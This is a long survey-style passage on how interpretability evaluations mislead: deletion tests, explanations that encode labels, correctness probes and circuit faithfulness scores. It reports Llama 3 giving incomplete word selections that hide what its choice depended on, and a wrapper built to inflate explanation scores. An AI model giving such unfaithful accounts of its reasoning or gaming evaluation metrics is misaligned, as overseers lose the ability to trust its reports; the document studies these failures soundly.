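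Zhao and Aletras compared the soft and hard versions by measuring how often each gave a real attribution a better score than a random one. Soft comprehensiveness did so 52.9% of the time and hard comprehensiveness 39.4%. For sufficiency, the figures were 46.2% (soft) and 34.9% (hard). Ties count as failures, so a figure below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that random attributions usually scored better. Still, a test that gives real attributions the better score in barely half of cases is weak evidence about any one of them.

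The comparison also assumes that real attributions are more faithful than random ones. Hooker and colleagues' results cast doubt on that for several popular methods, at least on images. If an attribution method is no better than chance, a good test should not distinguish the two. Soft erasure has another problem, since the attribution scores determine how much of the input is erased. Unless the tester fixes the total amount erased, an attribution that gives every word a score near 1 will erase nearly everything and appear highly comprehensive.

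A compromise is to train the model to handle missing inputs. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) fine-tunes an image classifier on partly hidden images and uses that version for most of its deletion tests. The fine-tuned classifier is probably closer to the original than a network trained from scratch would be, since it starts from the original, but it is still a different model from the one people wanted to understand.

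### Selections that give away the answer

Some attribution systems learn to select inputs by being rewarded when a second network can predict the answer from the selection. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found that this reward can lead a system to encode the answer in its choice of inputs rather than select the inputs that mattered.

One such system, L2X, had to select a single pixel from an image of a handwritten digit. Its second network then identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy. No single pixel contains that much information about a digit. The selecting network had classified the digit from the whole image and encoded the answer in the position of the pixel it selected, and the second network had learned to decode it. This explanation would score very well on a sufficiency test that used the second network, even though the selected pixel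 might be part of the blank background.

Jethani and colleagues point out that training another network on the selected pixels wouldn't expose the code, because the new network could learn it too. They instead use EVAL-X, an evaluator trained on images with randomly chosen pixels hidden, so that it has no code to learn. Given L2X's single pixels, EVAL-X was right 11.4% of the time, while guessing among ten digits would give about 10%. Given explanations from their own system, REAL-X, it was right 86.7% of the time.

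Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned this idea into a formal definition. Let $v$ be the set of inputs an explanation selects, $x_v = a$ their values, and $E_v = 1$ the fact that it selected them. The explanation encodes the label $y$ if, for some selections that actually occur,

$$P(y \mid x_v = a,\ E_v = 1) \neq P(y \mid x_v = a)$$

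Knowing which inputs an explanation selected can help predict the label even when their values are already known. Puli and colleagues give the example of an explanation that shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and their hair colour when it isn't. Neither fact indicates pneumonia, but a reader who knows the pattern can tell whether pneumonia is likely from which fact is shown.

The definition also covers a subtler case, where the selected inputs do matter but the explanation leaves out the input that determined which ones to select. Suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ are coin flips, and the label usually equals $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0. An explanation that shows only $a$ when $c$ is 1 and only $b$ when $c$ is 0 leaves out $c$. After the shown input is removed, the remaining inputs don't predict the label, so the explanation gets the best possible ROAR score.

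Language models produce explanations like this. Puli and colleagues had Llama 3 judge film reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow. That is it." and select the words that mattered. They told it to include everything the selection depended on. It selected only "hollow". When the ending changed to "oh wait, reverse the adjectives", it selected only "resplendent". In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that described the film but omitted the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

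Puli and colleagues proved that an encoding explanation can never get the best possible EVAL-X score. When explanations may show only one input, however, an encoding explanation can still outscore a non-encoding one. Their remedy, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for how much the selection itself reveals about the label. With a large enough penalty and accurate probability estimates, every encoding explanation scores below every non-encoding one. In practice, these estimates come from learned models, whose errors can change the ranking.

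Passing STRIPE-X shows that an explanation doesn't hide predictive inputs in its choice of what to show. The source of the labels determines whether the explanation describes the model or the data. Puli and colleagues recommend using the model's own predictions as labels when the goal is to explain the model.

### Raising the score without improving the attribution

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, attacked the deletion scores. They trained a detector to recognize whether a text was intact, a rationale alone or a text with its rationale removed, and wrapped it around an existing model. The wrapper passed on the original model's answer for intact texts, set the confidence in the predicted class to 1 for lone rationales, and set it to 0 for texts without their rationales.

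On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness score of attention-based attributions from 0.18 to 0.89, although the attributions and the model's performance on intact reviews stayed the same. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME got without the wrapper.

The high scores are accurate in one sense, because the wrapped model does lose all confidence when the rationale is removed. But the mechanism that causes this is not used when the model processes an ordinary review. The experiment proves that a model's behaviour on damaged texts can be entirely separate from its behaviour on intact ones, which is the most extreme form of the unfamiliar-input problem. It doesn't show that ordinary models behave this way. The risk of being misled by this is much lower when comparing two attributions of a fixed, untampered model than when running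 a public leaderboard where competitors submit their own models.

Hsia and colleagues also raised EVAL-X scores without changing the model. They took its predicted label for each review and selected the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. With ten words per review, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time. With 100 words, it was right 92.4% of the time, almost matching the original model's 92.5% on full reviews. Because these explanations used only the model's answers, they would have been the same for any other model that gave the same answers, however it reached them.

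### What a deletion test can still establish

Deletion directly tests whether the model's output would change if these words were missing, and it works best for that claim. If people will submit inputs with missing parts, such as forms with blank fields, the model's reaction to those inputs is part of the behaviour that needs explaining rather than an artefact of the test.

Comparing attributions of one fixed model can also help. The comparison should include random rankings, as DeYoung and colleagues' did, because the scores are hard to interpret without them. The tester should delete words in groups as well as singly, use more than one replacement, and avoid judging a method only by the operation that produced its scores. An attribution that repeatedly does no better than random under these conditions has probably missed what the model uses. One that wins under a single kind of deletion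 may only suit that kind, so its success is very little evidence that it found what the model uses.

There is much less support for ranking attribution methods in general by a single score. Song and colleagues still consider ROAR usable, but recommend reporting each method's score together with how blurred its maps are. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and propose that researchers state theirs, including what counts as an absent input and what baseline they compare the input with. Readers need the same information to interpret a deletion score.

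A well-run deletion test can show that an answer depended on certain words, but not how the model used them, and better replacements for those words won't change that. If deleting the friend's remark changes "Sydney" to "Canberra", and deleting other sentences of similar length doesn't, the answer depended on the remark. The model may have copied the city's name from it, or it may have recalled Canberra and then deferred to the friend. The test would give the same result in both cases, so distinguishing them requires looking at what happens between the input and the output.

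## When a probe predicts whether the model's answer is right, what has it found?

Researchers often train a probe on a model's internal activations to predict whether an answer the model has given is correct. This is called a correctness probe, or a hallucination probe when the errors of interest are invented facts. Such a probe can be quite accurate, but its accuracy doesn't establish that the model represents whether its answer is wrong, because the answer affects both the probe's labels and the activations it reads.

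### From graded answers to a probe

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, describe the usual recipe. They ask the model a question with a known answer $y$, and the model generates its own answer $\hat{y}$. They compare the two and assign a label $z$, which is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong. They also record the activations $h$ from the same generation. After many questions, they fit a probe, typically of the form

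$$P(z = 1) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the Australian example, the activations at the word "Sydney" would get the label 0. (Probes that predict which answer the model will give, right or wrong, raise different problems.)

Researchers usually report the AUC, which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Using a version of Mistral-7b, Orgad and colleagues got 0.85 on trivia questions with a probe that read the activations at the words that stated the answer, compared with 0.75 for the best score they could compute from the logits. On maths problems, the figures were 0.92 and 0.71.

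A probe can't pass this test by repeating the model's answer, because the label also depends on the truth. But the activations at "Sydney" contain information about the word "Sydney" and about the question. If unfinished answers are usually wrong, or the model usually gets questions about obscure people wrong, a probe can learn those patterns, and so could someone reading the transcript. Predicting correctness better than the logits do doesn't rule this out, because the logits are only part of the information available without a probe.

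### What the wording gives away

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested how well the visible answer alone predicts correctness. They had small language models write the conclusions of logical arguments, and compared probes with a classifier that used ten features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness. When they graded answers by keyword overlap, the classifier had an AUC of 0.870 in transfer tests, and the probes had 0.856.

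Two language models then graded the answers and agreed 99–100% of the time. For a model with 4 billion parameters (4B), the surface features scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818 under strict grading, compared with 0.970 and 0.837 under lenient grading. Combining the features with the activations added nothing. The models mostly failed by writing fragments or half-conclusions, so the errors were visible in the text.

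The grading method also matters. Strict grading cut the share of correct answers from 15.7% to 5.5%. Keyword overlap partly measures wording, so any activations that reflect wording will predict it, even on new problems. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports the same trouble in question answering. When its experiments replaced word-overlap grades with a language model's judgment of factual accuracy, every detection method did much worse, and answer length alone could match complex detectors.

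Even a grader that compares numbers correctly can produce misleading labels. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a 2.6B model that runs the same layers four times for each token. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of the model's answers to grade-school maths problems were right. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that Kirin could parse were right. Many of the answers marked wrong at the lower limit were solutions that had been cut off, so a probe trained on those labels would partly learn to predict long solutions.

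A similar circularity can arise when researchers sort errors into types. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, Pranav A and colleagues, 2026) divided wrong answers by whether the model repeated them when asked again, then tried to detect them by how much the model's answers disagreed. The errors it didn't repeat were easier to detect by 0.35 to 0.46 AUC, but disagreement had also defined the groups. When the groups were kept fixed and detection used a different measure, based on the wording of the full responses, a gap of 0.13 to 0.29 remained, so the difference was real but the shared measurement had inflated it.

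Surface features predict correctness less well when the answers are more polished. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested 4B and 8B models on hard maths problems. A correctness probe scored 0.81 on both, while eleven features of the reasoning text, such as how often the model backtracked, scored 0.78 and 0.77. They had decided in advance to credit the activations only if the probe led by at least 0.05, which it did not. Its lead was still statistically distinguishable from zero, and adding its score to the text features improved the prediction. The activations therefore contributed something, but the text features alone achieved most of the probe's success.

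### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

A probe is also a learning system, and a powerful one may solve a task that the target model has done little to help with. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing which tag goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang define

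$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A simple linear probe got 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A larger probe with a hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes would have seemed equally informative about ELMo if they had been scored only on the real task.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have scored well because each word's identity is easier to read there.

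*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of the control. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The paper points out that the best model for such a task is a pure memorizer, so the control may be too easy to compare fairly with real language. The control has a more serious limitation for correctness probes. It tests whether a probe can memorize words, so a highly selective probe could still be reading the length of the answer.

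Training a probe on randomly shuffled grades tests for another problem. If the probe still beats chance, something other than the grades is helping it. Kirin's shuffled probes picked the best of several candidate answers 33–42% of the time, when chance was 28%, and Kirin could not find out why. A probe trained on the real grades at an early layer beat chance by 0.12 but beat its shuffled control by only 0.06.

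Researchers also need to keep related examples together when they split the data. Kirin reports that earlier results on this model were inflated because examples built from the same source item were on both sides of the split. Villuri and colleagues held out entire logical structures, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognizing a structure it had seen in training. Neither precaution stops a probe from using surface cues that carry over to new questions.

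### Hard questions and other models

Question difficulty can also predict whether the answer is right. In Villuri and colleagues' generation experiment, four features related to difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, predicted correctness better than every probe that read the activations before the answer began.

Kirin examined difficulty in more detail, using synthetic logic questions. The first version of the test used all the text before the line marked as the final answer, but 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then. Kirin therefore used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only from answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point. The probe's AUC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in those tokens.

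On a second set of 1,164 harder questions, the probe scored 0.683, and a baseline combining token confidence with six facts about the question scored 0.681. Adding the activations to this baseline raised its score to 0.734, but the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The baseline had an advantage because one of the six facts was which option was correct, which nobody would know for a new question. However, the activations also contained information about which option was correct.

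Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question holds difficulty constant. Kirin's probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, so it was detecting more than difficulty. But a simple classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens scored 75%. The probe also did much better when the wrong answer would reach its conclusion first (76%) than when it wouldn't (52%), so it may have been detecting reasoning that was about to end too soon.

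Another model with more knowledge can check the text. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used a language model with web search to check the names, dates and citations in long responses, then trained probes on the resulting labels. A linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between repeated answers. The labels were noisy, since the checker missed about a fifth of the errors the team had planted and wrongly flagged 15.8% of unchanged items.

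Obeso and colleagues then used one model's probe to check text written by another. The AUC was usually within 0.02–0.04 of the probe's AUC on its own model's text. The probe has no access to the activations of the model that wrote the text, so nearly all of its success must come from the text and the reading model's own knowledge. Obeso and colleagues also conclude that their probes mostly capture signals that are not specific to one model. This makes the probes useful for detecting errors across models, but weak evidence about how a particular model produced its errors.

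*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct. The paper attributes this to Qwen's ability to answer more of the questions correctly. Accuracy alone therefore can't establish privileged information, which is information about a model that its inputs and outputs don't reveal. The target model may still have information about its own errors even when an outside model predicts them well, because the two may make their predictions in different ways.

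### The model that always said yes

To keep the wording of answers from revealing anything, Villuri and colleagues switched from having the model write conclusions to having it check them. They filled in 30 logical structures for 20 subjects each, which gave 600 arguments. They showed the model each argument's premises once with the true conclusion and once with a version altered by one edit, and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. This made 1,200 trials, and the correct answer was YES in half of them.

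The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES all 1,200 times, so its answers contained no information about which conclusions were valid. A probe on its activations still got an AUC of 0.964 on logical structures the probe hadn't been trained on.

Villuri and colleagues also measured the logit margin of YES over NO, a stage between the activations and the answer. If the model has to choose between the two words, it says YES whenever this margin is above 0. The margin was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.887 without any training. But it was above 0 for all of them, and its average was 4.6 standard deviations above 0. The logits still contained most of the information, and the model lost it in the last step by using the wrong cut-off.

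Changing the cut-off recovered most of the lost accuracy. Villuri and colleagues chose a new cut-off on 29 structures, tested it on the thirtieth, and repeated this for each structure. The new cut-off was about 2.93, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Labelling the top half of the margins YES worked equally well, but it requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid. Including four worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect. They moved the average margin to almost exactly 0, kept most of the ranking, and raised accuracy to about 82%.

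Larger models had less to repair:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's largely because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO.

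The margin and the answer are linked by construction, so finding that link isn't a discovery. Villuri and colleagues therefore checked whether changes in the prompt altered the ranking or only the offset. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer labels and option order, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from 0 (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the quality of the ranking changed much less. But a change in offset didn't explain every failure. When they told the 4B model to answer with arbitrary letters, its margin could rank the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, which no cut-off can fix.

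A high probe score doesn't mean the model followed the logic. A probe still scored 0.817 with the premises removed, because some altered conclusions sound odd on their own. The problem was worst for negated sentences, where a probe scored 0.933 from the conclusion alone. When the edit only swapped who did what to whom, the probe scored 0.592 from the conclusion alone and 0.915 from the full input, so some of the signal did depend on the premises.

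A maze task avoided this problem. The model read a series of moves on a grid and judged whether a stated final position was right. Every wrong position was the true endpoint of some other path, so the position alone didn't reveal whether it was right, and a probe that saw only the position scored exactly 0.500. On paths of four to six moves, the 0.6B model's margin scored 0.538 and its probe 0.581. The method that found a strong signal in the logic task found almost nothing on these longer paths, as expected if the model can't track them. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

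Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of the supposedly hidden information is already in the logits. Their logic results support this, but the probe's lead over the margin was larger in the short mazes, their cleanest task (about 0.12, against 0.076 in the logic task). They note that their tasks are synthetic and in English, that no model exceeds 8B parameters, and that a language model wrote many of the altered conclusions. They also note that they didn't test the cut-off by intervening on the activations.

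### Do models know more than they show?

Orgad and colleagues argue that a model may encode the right answer while repeatedly giving a wrong one. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose among them, which improved accuracy on all three tasks they tried. The gain was 30 to 40 points in some categories of question where the model was mostly wrong or gave no answer much more often than the others. Part of that gain comes from how the categories are defined. If the model gives the same wrong answer at least half the time, a majority vote must fail, so almost any other way of choosing will look better. But the probe was choosing between answers to the same question, and it couldn't do that just by recognizing hard questions.

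Orgad and colleagues also report evidence to the contrary. A probe trained on one task and tested on another rarely did better than the logits. They conclude that a model has several signals of truthfulness tied to particular skills, and that earlier work had probably overstated how general such signals are.

The strongest evidence for hidden knowledge comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define knowledge of a fact as the fraction of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher:

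$$K = \frac{\text{pairs with the correct answer ranked higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A model has hidden knowledge if some score computed from its activations gives a higher $K$ than every score computed from its output probabilities. For example, one question put to Gemma-2-9B was which company made the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Two correct and four incorrect answers made eight pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly. P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct, ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

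Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions and three models, with 1,000 sampled answers per question. The probe had the highest $K$ in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its $K$ was on average 40% higher than the best output score's, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts.

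A badly placed cut-off can't explain these results, because moving a cut-off doesn't change a ranking. But the probe had an advantage, because it was trained on about 2,000 questions and P(True) had no training. Each training pair also matched the model's top answer, when it was correct, with a wrong answer sampled more randomly, so the probe might have learned to favour answers the model was likely to give. The correct answers that the model never gave are evidence against this, because the model assigned them very low probability.

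Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found some information specific to each model. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations on that question or another model's. Across all questions, the model's own activations gave no reliable advantage. But the models were right and wrong on mostly the same questions (about 80% of factual ones), so a probe could predict one model's correctness by predicting another's.

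Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now did better than the other model's, closing about 5% of the remaining gap to a perfect score. On maths questions, they had no advantage. This design may exaggerate the difference, because anything an outside probe has learned about its own model's success pushes it towards the wrong prediction on these questions. But that exaggeration can only happen if activations contain information specific to the model they come from, so the design couldn't create the difference from nothing.

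The case for hidden knowledge is therefore strongest for the recall of obscure facts. It is weakest when it rests on a probe doing better than the model's written answer, and researchers who report that result should also report how well the logit margin does.

### The truth or the model's opinion

A probe that passes all these tests may still have found something other than correctness. Models tend to endorse their right answers and reject their wrong ones, so a probe trained on grades could learn to detect whether the model endorses its answer. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated correctness from endorsement by looking for cases where they conflict.

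Lu sampled eight answers to each question, kept one right and one wrong, and asked the model whether it believed each was correct. The activations came from the end of the answer, before this second question. Suppose $o$ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and $s$ is +1 if the model endorses it and −1 if it doesn't. In a simplified version of Lu's model, the activations are

$$x = \alpha\, o\, u + \beta\, s\, v + \text{noise}$$

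where $u$ is the direction for correctness, $v$ is the direction for the model's opinion, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are their strengths. Subtracting the average for wrong, rejected answers from the average for right, endorsed answers gives $2\alpha u + 2\beta v$, a mixture of both. Scored along this mixed direction, wrong answers that the model endorses differ from right answers that it rejects by an average of

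$$4\beta^2\lVert v\rVert^2 - 4\alpha^2\lVert u\rVert^2$$

If this is positive, the model's opinion outweighs correctness.

Lu tested four models of up to 14B parameters on maths problems and questions about film actors. One version of the direction was trained using only the grades, not the model's opinions. When it was trained on one subject and tested on the other, it still tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers the model rejected. This held in all eight comparisons, with AUCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

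The activations may still contain information about correctness. Lu chose cases where the model was confidently mistaken, so any signal related to its confidence was bound to mislead, and a more flexible probe might do better. Gekhman and colleagues' probe also ranked answers better than P(True), so it wasn't merely reproducing the probability the model gives when asked whether an answer is correct. But ordinary test data contain few confident mistakes, so a probe that follows the model's confidence can score very well on them and still fail on those mistakes, which are the errors people most need it to catch.

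It is also unclear whether the model uses the information these probes detect. Kirin tried steering the model along directions taken from probes and giving more computation to questions a probe marked as hard. Neither improved the model's answers, although other interventions might.

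## If a circuit reproduces the model's output, is it the right circuit?

A circuit is a claim about which parts of the network the model uses for a task, whereas a probe can find information the model never uses. The claim implies that the rest matters little, so researchers test it by switching off everything outside the circuit and checking whether what remains still produces the model's output. A circuit that passes can produce that output under the test's conditions, but other circuits may too, and different conditions may favour different ones.

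### The share of the output recovered

The most studied circuit in a language model comes from GPT-2 small and performs a task called indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers measure its output as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

Suppose this margin is 3.5 in the full model. It falls to 0.2 when researchers ablate (switch off) every component, and to 3.0 when they ablate only the components outside the circuit. The circuit's faithfulness score is then

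$$\frac{\text{circuit} - \text{fully ablated}}{\text{full model} - \text{fully ablated}} = \frac{3.0 - 0.2}{3.5 - 0.2} \approx 0.85$$

Subtracting 0.2 keeps the circuit from getting credit for the margin that remains when no components are working. Some studies skip this step and divide 3.0 by 3.5.

The score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, although people often describe it as the proportion of the model's behaviour that the circuit explains. As *CircuitKIT* (2026) notes, it is negative when the circuit does worse than the fully ablated baseline. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores as low as 0.07 and as high as 3.48. A score of 3.48 means that the circuit leaves out components that had been reducing the margin, so it shouldn't be read as a success.

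As with attributions, a circuit should be compared with the full model's output, mistakes included, because it is supposed to explain this model. But matching that output is not enough to show that the circuit is right. The whole network scores exactly 1, so researchers look for small circuits, and automated searches use the score to find them. A common method called ACDC repeatedly removes the connections that affect the output least. The remaining circuit matches the output because the search kept whatever was needed for a match. A match on a single prompt is especially weak evidence because, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out, the circuit could compute a very different function that happens to agree with the model's on that prompt.

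*MechRL* (2026), which trains a search system by rewarding it for high faithfulness scores, warns that a high score may be an artefact of the reward and adds three checks. The circuit should contain the components that human researchers found for the same behaviour, the behaviour should collapse when the circuit is ablated, and a random circuit of the same size should score badly. The last check estimates how easily a wrong circuit passes, but a random circuit is a weaker comparison than the other circuits that a search could have returned.

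### Eighty-five perfect circuits

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted those rivals in a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a standalone network, and 85 of them reproduced the full network's answers perfectly.

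They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron adds its two binary inputs, giving 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four possible input pairs. The neuron is an OR gate if any value above 0.5 counts as "true", and an AND gate if only values above 1.5 count. The number of possible interpretations multiplies across layers. The perfect circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

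Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. They tested each placement by intervening on the neurons and found 159 perfect placements, with at least one for each algorithm.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and keeping only the simplest circuits still left more than one.

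XOR is easy to match because it has only four distinct inputs. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of interpretations fell, at least up to four gates, so richer behaviour seems to allow fewer competing interpretations, though many may remain. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that language models could be different, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

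Someone who only needs to predict the network's answers can use any of the 85 circuits. But the circuits give incompatible accounts of how the network computes XOR, so anyone who wants to understand the computation has to choose between them.

Some of the variety may be superficial. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and should continue with D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with rare tokens also worked for common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

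Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their method could detect real differences by training small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the method did find different mechanisms in those models. They conclude that a search returns one circuit from a family of equivalent ones. If so, counting circuits exaggerates the number of rival explanations, but a researcher who publishes one of them as "the" mechanism still claims too much about its individual connections.

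### How the rest of the network is switched off

Researchers can "switch off" a component by replacing its activations with zeros, with their average over many prompts, or with its activations on one other prompt, which is called resampling. They can switch off whole components or only particular connections, at every word of the prompt or only at some. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much these choices matter.

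The researchers who discovered the GPT-2 circuit reported a score of 87% after replacing whole attention heads with averages at specific word positions. Miller and colleagues kept the averages and positions but cut individual connections instead of whole heads, which matched how the circuit was originally specified, and the median score rose well above 100%. Scores were lower when they used resampling instead of averages or ablated at every position instead of specific ones, and some combinations gave scores below 0%.

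The score even depends on whether researchers average the margins before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%, although it doesn't match the model on either prompt. If researchers calculate the percentage for each prompt first, they get 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that the real circuit also matched GPT-2 fairly well on average but was far off on many individual prompts.

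Better measurement can't remove all of this variation, because different ablations require the circuit to do different tasks. Miller and colleagues give the example of a tiny transformer built to compute the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position. Replacing that connection's activations with zeros destroys the information, so the circuit must include the connection. Replacing them with activations from another prompt changes nothing, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the circuit can leave the connection out.

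Averaging activations over many prompts about John and Mary preserves the information GPT-2 uses to predict that the next word is a name. A circuit tested with these averages therefore only has to select which name. Miller and colleagues recommend using zeros instead when researchers want the circuit to include the mechanism for predicting a name at all.

Ablation also gives the remaining components unusual inputs. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether this causes worse circuits to get better faithfulness scores. They scored pairs of equally large circuits, found by four search methods, on how closely their output probabilities matched the full model's. They then measured how often each circuit gave the model's own answer, mistakes included, on new prompts (one task instead counted any valid completion). In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending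 on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

In 96 of 100 selected cases, restoring some of the full model's signals reversed the wrong choice, so the unusual inputs were at least part of the cause. But the second measure also compares an ablated model's output with the full model's. A circuit that scores better on it reproduces the model's answers more reliably but may still use a different process from the model's.

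*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) combined all these choices in one study of GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task. It varied seven aspects of the analysis, including the search objective, the ablation and the metric, and took every option from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were most involved and how many components took part, similar to what a company might file under the EU's AI Act.

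Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) to late layers. The median pair of circuits had 4% of their connections in common. Using the same metric throughout reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%.

Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, since a circuit with 10 connections and one with 10,000 will get different descriptions. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and looked only at the layers, the descriptions differed 27.1% of the time, against 38.2% for random circuits. The searches therefore did better than chance, but not reliably enough for two auditors to agree.

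Many of these circuits reproduced the model badly. A third of them had only 10 connections, and circuits that small were right on about half the examples, no better than guessing between the two names. A stricter output test would therefore remove some of the disagreement. Mahale's study also covers only one model and one task.

Mahale argues that the circuits are not equivalent versions of one mechanism, because the examples they got right rarely overlapped more than chance would predict. Bayat Makou and colleagues found the opposite, but they used one search method and changed only the words in the prompts. Both results can be correct if changing the ablation changes the task.

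### Intervening on the steps in between

A list of components doesn't explain what they compute. Causal scrubbing, as Barez and colleagues describe it, tests an explanation of a component's role by replacing its activations with ones from inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If a component supposedly detects only whether a number is even, replacing its activation for 4 with its activation for 10 should leave the output unchanged.

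Causal abstraction extends this to whole algorithms. The network and a simpler algorithm must have the same counterfactual behaviour, meaning they respond alike to corresponding changes (*Causal Abstraction*, 2023). In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use a task in which a network sees two pairs of objects and must answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches ($B_1$ for the first, $B_2$ for the second) and answers "yes" if the results agree.

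Suppose the input is two circles and two squares. Both pairs match, so the correct output is "yes". Researchers then run the network on an input whose first pair is a circle and a triangle, copy the activations that supposedly hold $B_1$ from that run into the original run, and finish the original run. The algorithm now has a mismatch and a match, so its output is "no". If the network still outputs "yes", the explanation is wrong about those activations. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and the fraction of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's is the interchange intervention accuracy.

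In general, if $L$ is the network and $H$ the algorithm, every intervention $i$ under consideration should satisfy

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

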